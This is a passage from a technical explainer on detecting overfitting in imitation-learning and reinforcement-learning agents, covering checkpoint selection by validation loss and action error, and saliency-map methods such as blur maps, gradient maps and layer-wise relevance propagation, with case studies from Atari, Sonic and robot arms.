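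History can sometimes help. In the hammer task, Mandlekar and colleagues found that a network with memory reached 71.3% success, against 17.3% for one without. But when they also gave the network with memory the speed of the arms' grippers, its success fell to 8.7%. They suspect that it overfitted to this extra information. Both history and gripper speed contain information about what the human had just been doing, and it would have been hard to guess in advance which one would help.

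### Does validation loss predict success?

In supervised learning, engineers keep the checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training) with the lowest validation loss. A rising validation loss is the standard sign of overfitting. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this rule on networks trained on human demonstrations by running each checkpoint 50 times in simulation. The table gives success rates for the network with memory. In the "Square" task, a robot arm puts a square nut on a rod.

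| Task and input | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | 7.3% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Square, camera images | 35.3% | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Hammer, object positions | 4.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| Hammer, camera images | 0.0% | 58.7% | 72.0% |

Validation loss was lowest early in training, but the success rate kept rising long afterwards, in many cases while the loss rose too. More validation data did not help to identify the best checkpoint. When Mandlekar and colleagues held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded at the nut task 2.7% of the time, while the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time.

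The last checkpoint may be closer to the best than the table suggests. With object positions as input, each training run had 40 checkpoints. If all 40 had a true success rate of 74%, the best score over 50 attempts would be about 86% by chance. Chance can't explain the 7.3%, however.

Loss and success can rise together partly because the loss depends on the policy's confidence as well as its choices. Suppose a policy has two actions to choose from and always takes the more probable one. If it gives the human's action a probability of 0.6 on 80% of frames and 0.4 on the rest, it is right 80% of the time and its average loss is 0.59. If, after more training, it gives the human's action a probability of 0.99 on 90% of frames and 0.001 on the rest, it is right 90% of the time, but its loss rises to 0.70 because the few confident errors add so much to the average. So a rising validation loss is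 weak evidence that an agent has memorised anything.

### Measuring the action instead of the loss

Many recent robot policies start from random noise and turn it into a movement in small steps. Their training loss scores the individual steps at every level of noise, not the final movement. Action error instead measures the difference between the movement the policy finally outputs and the one the human made.

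Cowling compared the two measures on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, which a person had recorded by controlling the arm remotely, and compared 82 checkpoints with 930 attempts on the real robot. Cowling tracked two of the noise-based kinds throughout training. Their validation loss rose two- to fivefold, while their action error stayed level or fell by as much as 29%.

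Within each kind of policy, lower action error went with more success, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the relationship disappeared. Between kinds of policy, it reversed. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. A rank correlation compares two orderings, and a useful error measure should have one near −1 with success. Part of the reversal came from scoring some policies over longer movements than others.

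The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, mostly because the arm never moved. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the human always moved. The cause resembles the inertia problem of the cloned cars. The recordings began with a pause, and an arm at rest in one frame was usually at rest in the next. When Cowling cut the pauses and retrained, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The validation numbers had not predicted this improvement. The tests also took place in dimmer light than the recordings, which contributed to the failures.

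*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, by Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), reports a more favourable result. They compared policies trained on 7,000 hours of robot data, with 50 attempts at each of three real tasks. Policies with lower action error on held-out data succeeded more often, as did policies with lower training loss. Validation loss had no significant relationship with success.

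In Cowling's study, by contrast, the policies trained on 12 demonstrations had the lowest training loss and the least success. The results probably differ because the studies varied different things. Cowling varied the amount of data, and training loss is misleading in that comparison because 12 demonstrations are easy to memorise. Allshire and colleagues kept the data the same and varied the network and the amount of training. Their 7,000 hours of data are also far harder to memorise.

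Action error can also be a better measure if it is calculated only where it matters, as with the frames near the pits. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, used an AI model to mark the moments in the demonstrations when precision counts, such as a grasp or an insertion. They also smoothed the predicted movements and allowed small differences in timing. Across 27 policies on simulated tasks, these changes strengthened the rank correlation between action error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. Marking the critical moments alone brought it to −0.78. When only the amount of training data varied, the correlation with success was +0.90 for ordinary action error and −0.70 for the new measure.

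The measure still depends on who made the recordings. In tests on a real robot arm, different operators recorded the training and validation data for two tasks. When Huang and colleagues tested the policies for these tasks in new surroundings, those with higher ordinary error tended to perform better. They suggest that a policy can have a high error just because its style differs from the new operator's. Each comparison included only four policies, so these correlations are rough.

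The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports less encouraging results for six policy checkpoints running on a Google robot. Low action error had an average correlation of only 0.308 with real success, while success in a visually matched simulation had a correlation of 0.924. The action error measurements came from 25 training demonstrations, so this was a weak test of held-out error.

*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,700 trials in which a five-fingered robot hand had to grasp and plug in a network cable. People recorded the demonstrations by remote control. Of 67 measures computed on held-out recordings, only five reliably tracked how often a policy plugged in the cable, and only within one family of policies. All five measured how short and smooth the predicted movement was. None of the 67 tracked success at grasping.

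### Choosing a checkpoint

The best way to choose a checkpoint is to run several in the environment and compare their returns. This is easy in a video game, but the choice of levels matters. Comparing returns on the training levels can favour the checkpoint that has memorised them most thoroughly, so it is better to use new levels. The final score should then come from a third set of levels, because the chosen checkpoint's score on the second set is partly due to luck.

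Stopping training at a fixed point is risky when performance varies as much as it did for Kanervisto and colleagues' Minecraft agents. The agents' average reward over 200 games could jump from 9.5 to 13.1 depending on when training stopped, and it showed no steady improvement after two million updates. Tests on real robots more typically use ten attempts, and Cowling estimates that a success rate from ten attempts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

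When testing every checkpoint is impractical, action error on whole held-out recordings can help decide when to stop training and produce a shortlist of similar policies to test. If there is no time even for this, the last checkpoint is likely to be a better choice than the one with the lowest validation loss. It did better in all eight comparisons that Mandlekar and colleagues report, some of which used networks without memory.

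### Finding the feature responsible

Suppose every recorded pit has a cloud above it as well as nine blocks. One agent learns to follow the blocks and another learns to follow the cloud. If the new levels have neither, all six curves can be identical for the two agents. The curves would show that something is wrong in both cases, but not which part of the image is responsible.

De Haan and colleagues could attribute the lost reward to the symbol because they had added it and had trained a matching policy without it. Mandlekar and colleagues could identify gripper speed as the cause because they had added it to a policy that worked. An engineer with a failing agent usually has no such comparison. The engineer could create one by hiding parts of the observation and retraining, but even the toy game's ten inputs allow 1,024 combinations, and a camera image has no ready list of features to hide.

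## How is a saliency map of an agent computed?

A saliency map is a heat map of what affects an agent's output. It lets an engineer look for the feature behind a failure without hiding features one by one and retraining. The most direct way to compute one is to alter part of the frame and measure how much the output changes. Gradient maps get a similar result by taking the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, and layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the pixels.

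### Blurring one spot at a time

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes a method of the first kind. Its agents receive greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels and carry a memory of earlier frames. They have two outputs. The policy outputs one number per action, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The value estimate V predicts future reward. A map of the policy takes five steps:

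1. Run the agent on the current frame I and record its logits, π_u(I).
2. Make a blurred copy of the frame, A(I, σ_A), in which each pixel is a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a standard deviation σ_A of 3 pixels.
3. Pick a location (i, j) and mix the blurred copy into the original around it, which gives an altered frame I′.
4. Run the agent on I′, leaving the earlier frames as they were, and score the location by how far the logits moved.
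5. Repeat at every fifth pixel across and down, then stretch the grid of scores to the size of the frame and overlay it as a colour.

The formula for the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I, σ_A) ⊙ M(i, j),

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M(i, j) is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, shaped like a Gaussian around (i, j) with a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the mask peaks at 1, the blurred copy has a weight of 0.61 five pixels from the centre and 0.14 ten pixels away. The score is

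S = ½‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. If the logit for jumping falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and the logit for running rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score is ½(1.0² + 0.2²) = 0.52.

The value estimate has its own map, computed with the score ½(V(I) − V(I′))². The two maps can differ without either being wrong. For example, the points display at the top of the screen may be very useful for predicting future reward but irrelevant to whether the agent should jump now.

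Using logits instead of probabilities gave sharper maps. One likely reason is that probabilities barely change when an agent is nearly certain. Suppose there are two actions and the logit for jumping is 8 higher than the other. If a blur lowers the jump logit by 2, the probability of jumping only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975. The score is 2 with logits but about 0.000005 with probabilities. The drawback of using logits is that a region can score highly even though blurring it would almost never change what the agent does.

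The method is slow. Scoring every fifth pixel gives a 16 by 16 grid, which takes 257 runs of the network per frame and more than half a million for an episode of 2,000 frames. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed a version that spaces its blurs one radius apart. A map took 22.84 seconds with a radius of 1 pixel, 5.79 seconds with 2 pixels and 0.38 seconds with 9.

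### Why blur?

Covering each region with a grey square would be simpler, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this to find which parts of an image mattered to an image classifier. But a square adds a colour and four edges that were not in the picture, and the network may react to those. In the platform game, a grey square on empty sky could look like a background block. An agent that follows blocks might jump at it, and the map would then highlight the empty sky.

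A blur mostly removes detail without adding any. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, spreads out its pixels and gives the policy less precise information about where the ball is. But blurring changes almost nothing inside a large area of one colour, because every pixel already matches its neighbours. Such an area scores close to zero even if the agent relies on its colour. Huber and colleagues also found that maps made with blurring were still specific to the type of alteration, a problem that blurring is meant to reduce.

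### The size of the patch

The toy agent from earlier, with ten weights of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, shows how much a saliency map depends on the size of the altered region. We treat the agent's total, which is 1 at a recorded pit, as its only logit, and set inputs to 0 instead of blurring them.

| Inputs set to 0 | New total | Score | Does the agent still jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pit | 0.9 | ½(0.1)² = 0.005 | Yes |
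| One block | 0.9 | ½(0.1)² = 0.005 | Yes |
| Three blocks | 0.7 | ½(0.3)² = 0.045 | Yes |
| Five blocks | 0.5 | ½(0.5)² = 0.125 | No, it is exactly at the threshold |
| All nine blocks | 0.1 | ½(0.9)² = 0.405 | No |

With a patch large enough to cover all nine blocks, the blocks score 81 times as high as the pit, and the map shows the agent's reliance on them. If the patch is the size of one block, the map has ten equally bright spots, and the blocks look no more important than the pit. Both maps are correct, but they measure different changes to the same agent. Because the change is squared, the score grows with the square of the number of blocks in the patch.

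The Atari settings would probably produce a map close to the second one. If each block were 8 pixels wide, a mask centred on one block would have only 28% of its full strength at the middle of the next.

The map can even be blank when an agent relies entirely on the blocks. If the agent jumps whenever it detects at least one block, removing any single block changes nothing, so all nine blocks score zero, and so does the pit. When looking for memorised scenery, it therefore helps to try several patch sizes, including some that cover whole groups of similar objects.

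### Counting only the chosen action

The blur score adds up changes in every logit, including those of actions the agent didn't take. If a blur raises each of six logits by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but the score is ½ × 6 = 3.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess. A program uses a bishop to trap two enemy pieces, and its queen has no part in the manoeuvre. Removing the queen makes the program rate every move lower, so methods that measure the overall change highlight the queen anyway.

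Their alternative, SARFA, starts from the agent's estimated return for each action and applies softmax to those estimates. It then combines two quantities. Δp is the fall in the chosen action's share when the region changes. K is 1/(1 + D), where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the shares of the other actions changed relative to each other. The score is their harmonic mean,

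S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

If Δp is 0.6 and the other actions keep their proportions, K is 1 and the score is 0.75. If those proportions change enough that D is 4, K drops to 0.2 and the score to 0.3. A change that raises every estimate equally has a Δp of 0 and a score of 0.

Counting only the chosen action makes sense for explaining a single move. Huber and colleagues also found that it made blur maps depend much more on the network's final layer, which has the most direct effect on the decision. The K term is less obviously useful for detecting memorisation, because it gives a low score to a background detail that shifts several actions at once, which the engineer would want to know about.

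### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how fast the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Near a particular image I₀, a network's score f is approximately linear:

f(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂f/∂I at I₀.

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w. In a colour image, each pixel has three entries, and its saliency is the largest of their absolute values. For an agent, f can be the logit of the chosen action or the value estimate.

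Backpropagation computes w. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here it continues back to the pixels and the weights stay fixed. Computing a map takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of pixels.

In the toy game, the gradient is 0.1 for the pit and for each block. It is also 0.1 for all ten inputs on flat, empty ground, where they are all off, because switching on a block there would raise the total by 0.1. A gradient map can therefore highlight a place where an object would matter, even if no object is there.

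Gradient maps of real networks tend to look like speckle. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, call them "extremely noisy" and consider blur maps clearer, though they take more computation. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* suggests that gradient maps are noisy because the small change that moves the output most is often a scatter of pixel values that no real frame would contain. A blur map measures change in a direction that has a visual meaning, from the sharp frame towards the blurred one. Its score is roughly half the squared slope of the output in that direction, multiplied by the squared distance between the two frames.

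SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients from several copies of the frame with random noise added. Using 20 copies takes 20 times as much computation. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, and averaging doesn't help much with this. Where the output has levelled off, as in the agent that needs just one block out of nine, the gradient can be zero for features that the agent depends on.

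### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a portion. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, build it on a conservation rule. The relevance in each layer should add up to the same total, so the pixels' relevances R_p satisfy

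Σ_p R_p = f(x).

Each neuron j receives a contribution z_ij = x_i w_ij from each neuron i below it, where x_i is that neuron's activity and w_ij is the weight of the connection. Their sum is z_j. In the simplest rule, neuron j passes its relevance R_j down in proportion to those contributions:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) R_j.

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 0.4 and 0.2. Each neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it, and the process repeats down to the pixels. Constant terms in the network absorb some relevance, so the total is only approximately conserved.

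For the toy agent, the relevance of an input is its weight times its value. At a recorded pit, the pit gets 0.1 and the blocks together get 0.9, for a total of 1. On empty ground every input gets 0, unlike in the gradient map. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied LRP to Atari agents in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). They write that, unlike a gradient map, LRP explains the output itself "rather than its local variation".

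An LRP map also needs only one forward and one backward pass. However, the simplest rule can assign very large relevances when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1.00 and −0.99, then z_j is 0.01, and the inputs receive 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues offer two fixes. One adds a small constant ε to the size of z_j, which absorbs some of the relevance. The other, the αβ-rule, distributes relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β.

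A popular setting, α = 1 and β = 0, ignores negative contributions. Suppose three inputs contribute 0.7, 0.7 and −0.4 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. The simplest rule gives them those amounts of relevance, while this setting gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the map omits the evidence against the action.

This setting produces clean pictures, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the network's final layers have little influence on them. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches one that turns every input into the same pattern, apart from its overall size. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. A map of an agent could look the same for "jump"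 and for "run on".

The simplest rule avoids this fault. In networks built from standard linear layers, max-pooling and ReLU units (which set negative values to zero), it gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient, so it inherits the gradient's noise. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) develops a theory of why maps from rules like the positive-only one can look convincing yet hardly change when someone randomises the network's parameters. According to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), an LRP variant called LRP-γ has given highly faithful maps for two newer kinds of network, Transformers and Mamba.

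### From pixels to objects

Heat maps are hard to compare with each other, especially when there are thousands. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) reduce the maps to one number per object, such as the ball or the paddle. They call the set of numbers a hierarchical attention profile, or h-profile.

They first use LRP to pass the output back to the last hidden layer, which gives each neuron k in that layer a relevance R_k. To save time and reduce noise, they keep only the smallest set T of neurons that accounts for at least 90% of the relevance. They then start again from each of those neurons, with a relevance of 1, and propagate it down to the pixels. The profile of an object o is

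h(o) = (1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} Σ_{k∈T} R_k(x) · R_o^(k)(x),

where X is a set of observations and R_o^(k)(x) is the relevance that neuron k sends to all the pixels of the object, added together.

Suppose two neurons have relevances of 0.7 and 0.3. The first gets 20% of its relevance from the pit and 80% from the blocks, and the second gets 90% from the pit and 10% from the blocks. The pit's score is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, and the blocks' score is 0.59. For gradient or blur maps, Beylier and colleagues use a simpler method. They take absolute values, normalise each map, add up the saliency inside each object and average over the observations.

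The set X contains 50 labelled observations, in which every object is present and none overlap. Beylier and colleagues normally use the same 50 for every agent and every checkpoint in a given environment. Any difference between two profiles must then come from the networks, not the observations.

The agents in the toy game have no hidden neurons, so the profile is the average relevance of each object. The agent trained on one level scores 0.1 for the pit and 0.9 for the blocks. In the version where every level has its own tile design, agents trained on 9 and 81 levels score 0.5 and 0.9 for the pit. Their profiles on their recorded levels differ even though their returns on those levels are identical.

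This works only if someone has labelled the blocks as an object. A profile of "character", "pit" and "coin" would leave out the scenery, where a memorising agent's relevance is likely to be, so the background needs its own entry. In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps all put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while LRP put more on the objects. They took this as a reason to prefer LRP. Putting more saliency on the objects makes the profiles easier to read, but it isn't evidence that LRP is more accurate, since an agent may really be using the background.

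An object's size also affects its score. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, it got a substantially higher score even before training. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier corrected for size by dividing the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average for the whole frame. In the toy game, where all ten inputs have the same relevance, this measure gives 1 for both the pit and the blocks. It shows how strongly each part of an object counts. For an agent that follows many small pieces of scenery, the h-profile is more informative because it shows how much an object counts in total.

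Different methods can produce different profiles for the same agent, so their profiles are not interchangeable. For example, if an agent has a weight of 0.5 on the pit and 0.5 spread evenly over the nine blocks, LRP divides the relevance equally between the pit and the blocks. Removing one input at a time gives the pit 0.125 and the nine blocks 0.0139 in total, or 90% and 10%, because this method squares each change, which shrinks small changes more than large ones. Comparing one object across agents, using one method, is safer than comparing two objects within an agent.

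### What the score leaves out

A blur map shows how much the output changes when part of the frame changes, but not whether the change is for the better. At a recorded pit, removing all nine blocks lowers the toy agent's total from 1 to 0.1, and the agent falls in. On flat ground with nine stray blocks, removing them lowers the total from 0.9 to 0, and the agent stops making a pointless jump. The score is 0.405 in both cases. LRP's simplest rule keeps the sign, so it can show that the blocks pushed the agent towards jumping, but not that jumping was a mistake.

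The map doesn't show why a region affects the agent's choice. A bright patch over the blocks above a pit might mean that the agent uses them to decide whether to jump, or only to time a jump it would make anyway. These two habits can look the same in a single frame, though the second would hurt the agent's performance less in a level without blocks.

A dark region is also ambiguous, because the blur method alters only the current frame and an agent with memory may already have what it needs from earlier ones. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* tries a separate test for this, shrinking the memory's contents by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. This measures how important memory is at each moment, but doesn't show what the memory contains.

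## Can saliency maps tell a memorising agent from one with a general strategy?

Saliency maps can distinguish a memorising agent from one with a general strategy, at least when the memorising agent relies on a small and distinct part of the screen. In a controlled test, researchers planted such a cue, and blur maps distinguished the agents that used it from those that couldn't. Researchers have also used saliency maps to find cues that nobody planted, such as the timer in *Sonic*. But the agents in these studies learned from reward or from a program's play, so the evidence about human demonstrations is indirect.

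### Hint pixels

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* reports a controlled test in which the expert demonstrator was a strong Atari agent, not a human. The researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame that showed the action the expert was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choice from the frame. These agents could learn to copy the hint and ignore the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so the game itself was their only useful source of information.

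The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. They couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with the overfit agents' saliency concentrated on the hint pixels.

The overfit agents played well because the hints stayed correct. An agent's own moves soon lead to frames that are in no recording, so the expert presumably kept computing new hints during play. Scrambling those hints should have exposed the overfit agents without a saliency map, but a tester would first have to suspect the hint pixels. A map helps by narrowing down which pixels to test.

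The hint pixels in this test were easy to find on the saliency map because they were in one fixed place, far from anything relevant, and the researchers knew where to look. Blocks directly above a pit would be harder to pick out, because a blur centred on the pit would also affect the lowest blocks. The test therefore shows that a map can reveal a cue researchers already know about, but not how often it would reveal an unknown one.

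### Can people read the maps?

The researchers also surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, and said which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with the saliency maps overlaid and answered again.

| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
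| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. If the 26 students who named an agent the second time had all guessed, 18 or more of them would have picked the control agent about 4% of the time. So the maps probably helped, although 13 of the 31 students still didn't give the right answer. But some students may have changed their minds just because they saw the videos twice. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how large that effect was.

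The survey also asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 67.7% of the students named the ball when they had only the video. With the maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels. Some still named the ball, because the map highlighted both in some frames.

The share of students who thought the control agent mainly used the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% after they saw the saliency maps, probably because the maps showed the agent also tracking the paddle and the bricks. A single wrong cue is easier to spot on a map than a sound strategy that uses several objects.

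### The kill shot in Pong

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* also describes a case that the researchers did not create on purpose. A Pong agent trained on reward beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

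The saliency maps suggested that the agent was not tracking the ball to make its shot. As the ball approached, saliency fell almost entirely on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. After the shot, when neither paddle could affect the outcome, saliency shifted to the ball.

The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves. The ball and the opponent behave deterministically in this version of Pong, so the same moves produce the same result every time. The agent therefore needs to know little more than the position of its own paddle. If so, it has overfitted to one opponent. Its strategy resembles the memorised action sequences that Justesen and colleagues found in their Zelda agents.

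This evidence is weaker than the hint-pixel test because there was no control agent to compare with. The Pong agent also has a memory, so the ball could be dark on the map even if the agent had a good general strategy, because it could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames. Testing the agent against an opponent that moves differently would help to distinguish memorisation from a general strategy.

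The researchers also used saliency maps to work out why some reward-trained agents never reached human level. In the racing game Enduro, saliency fell on the distant mountains instead of a nearby car that the agent needed to avoid. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to ignore the ghosts and track the corridors, which change appearance as Pac-Man eats the dots. The researchers therefore checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

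The Enduro agent may well have relied on scenery, but that alone doesn't make it a memorising agent in the sense used here. It would also have to do well where it trained, which it didn't.

### The timer in Sonic

The *Sonic* agent from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* is a better example because the researchers followed up its saliency maps with two experiments. The maps highlighted the timer and the scenery. The agent earned reward for moving further right, and it trained on 47 levels until it reached a reward of 5,000. The researchers then tested it on 11 levels it had never seen.

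An agent can rely on a timer because the game is deterministic. If it plays a level the same way each time, it always reaches a given ledge at, say, 12 seconds. The rule "jump at 12 seconds" then works as well as "jump at the ledge". The timing rule fails in a new level because the ledge is somewhere else.

The scrolling scenery gives similar information. A cloud at a fixed horizontal position c in the level appears on the screen at c − x, where x is the position of the view's left edge. If c is 2,100 and the agent needs to jump when x is 2,000, the cloud is 100 pixels from the left edge at that moment. Many games scroll distant scenery more slowly, but its position on the screen still depends on the agent's progress. This is especially useful to this agent because its reward depends on horizontal progress.

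To test whether the agent relied on the timer, as the saliency map suggested, the researchers first trained another agent that received only the scoreboard, which includes the timer. This agent reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, so the scoreboard was enough to do well there, but the result doesn't show that the original agent depended on it.

They then trained agents on the normal image with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, using two kinds of network. The table gives the average reward on the unseen levels.

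| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains of 89 and 120 are probably not due to chance. Taking information away from the agent improved its play on new levels, as it did when de Haan and colleagues removed the symbol that showed the previous action. Here, though, a saliency map had shown which input to remove.

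Hiding the scoreboard closed only 2% or 3% of the gap between 5,000 on the training levels and about 1,100 on the new ones, though the comparison is rough because the test used its own starting positions. So the map correctly identified a harmful cue, but that cue accounted for little of the failure.

The ten-weight example suggests one reason. Hiding one of the nine blocks during training spreads the weight over the remaining nine inputs, so the pit's weight rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. The *Sonic* agents may likewise have relied more on the clouds and textures once the timer was gone. The evidence that the agents used the clouds comes only from the maps, so it is weaker than the evidence about the timer.

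### How saliency changes during training

A saliency map of a finished agent doesn't show when the agent started to rely on a cue. Beylier and colleagues computed their object profiles throughout training, for agents that learned from reward. They compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, with ten agents for each. Two of them, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly from recent play. The other two, DQN and QR-DQN, estimate the return of each action and learn from a replay buffer, a store of past play.

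Early in training, saliency moved away from the bricks and the score display and towards the ball and the paddle in all four algorithms, before the agents' scores noticeably improved. The algorithms later diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents but about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the replay buffer.

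To see whether the difference affected behaviour, they changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original.

A Δr of 0 means the agent plays as well as before, and −1 means it scores nothing. Δr stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO agents but approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN agents. As a control, the researchers changed a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any agent.

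The QR-DQN agents are the most informative. Their final score in the normal game was about 400, the same as for A2C and PPO, so their learning curves gave no sign that their scores would collapse when the bricks changed colour. Their saliency profile did give a sign, because it showed that they relied heavily on the bricks. This was not conclusive, since bricks matter in Breakout and a good agent may well use them. Only the recolouring showed that the agents depended on the bricks' colour, which is irrelevant to the task. Beylier and colleagues also found the heavy reliance on bricks when they repeated the analysis with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps.

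The same researchers tested a more obviously irrelevant object by adding a second ball, which earned no reward, to a custom version of Pong. Trained agents had most of their saliency on the rewarded ball, but some remained on the other. The researchers then gave 20 agents 100 trials each, in which an agent could go for either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, but still sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

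### An arm that presses buttons from memory

An irrelevant cue can also come from outside the image. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agent received a camera image and proprioception, meaning signals about the position of its joints and the forces on them. The buttons never moved, so once the agent had the colour from the display, it could reach the right button by joint position alone. More of its saliency fell on proprioception than on vision.

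When the researchers trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, significantly more saliency fell on the image of the buttons. They suggest that the original agents, trained with fixed buttons, had overfitted to a redundant sense. An imitator could do the same if it learned from a human who demonstrated the task with fixed buttons.

This comparison is less convincing than the one in Breakout. The agents with moving buttons had a reward of about −4.5, against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so more saliency on the buttons did not come with a good general strategy. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones.

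### Comparing the map with a human's gaze

In the examples so far, researchers judged whether a highlighted region was relevant. Eye tracking is a more independent reference because it records what a skilled player looked at. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared human gaze with blur-based saliency maps of PPO agents in six Atari games. The agents learned from reward, and humans supplied only the gaze data.

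The human experts had played the games almost frame by frame, which gave them time to look around properly. Guo and colleagues used recordings of their gaze to train a network that predicts where a human would look in any frame. This let them compare human and agent attention even in situations that only an agent reached. For each game, they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play and measured the correlation between the agent's saliency map and the predicted gaze.

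The average correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after. For comparison, the gaze network's correlation with real human gaze was 0.56, and maps from agents that differed only in their random seed had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. So training made the maps more human-like, but they still differed a lot from human gaze.

As an agent trained, its similarity to human gaze rose with its score, with an average correlation of 0.81. This is weak support for using gaze as a test of good strategy, because almost anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with the score. The scores also came from the training games, in versions with no randomness in how actions took effect, so a high score could partly reflect memorised moves.

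Human gaze may be more useful for explaining particular failures. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life, in the five games where it still made serious mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the saliency maps were less human-like in these frames than in normal play. In one example, the map did not highlight an approaching enemy that a human would have looked at. An agent that fails this way needs to learn which objects matter. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more human-like than usual. The agent's saliency fell on Pac-Man and the ghost, where a human would have looked, but the agent still ran into the ghost. It needs to learn how to respond to the objects that matter.

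They also tested the agents on frames from late in the games, which the human experts had reached and the agents had not. The similarity between the agents' saliency maps and human gaze fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, possibly because these frames contained new objects. It rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where the late frames have familiar kinds of objects, but more of them and faster ones.

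A mismatch with human gaze does not prove that the agent has memorised something. People can keep track of an object without looking at it, and some relevant things need only an occasional glance. When Guo and colleagues trained Breakout agents to give nearly full weight to rewards in the distant future, the saliency maps highlighted the number of remaining lives, which matters to the game even though humans rarely looked at it. In the platform game, a map that highlights blocks the demonstrator never looked at would be a good reason to remove the blocks and see whether the agent plays differently.

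### More training levels make maps easier to read

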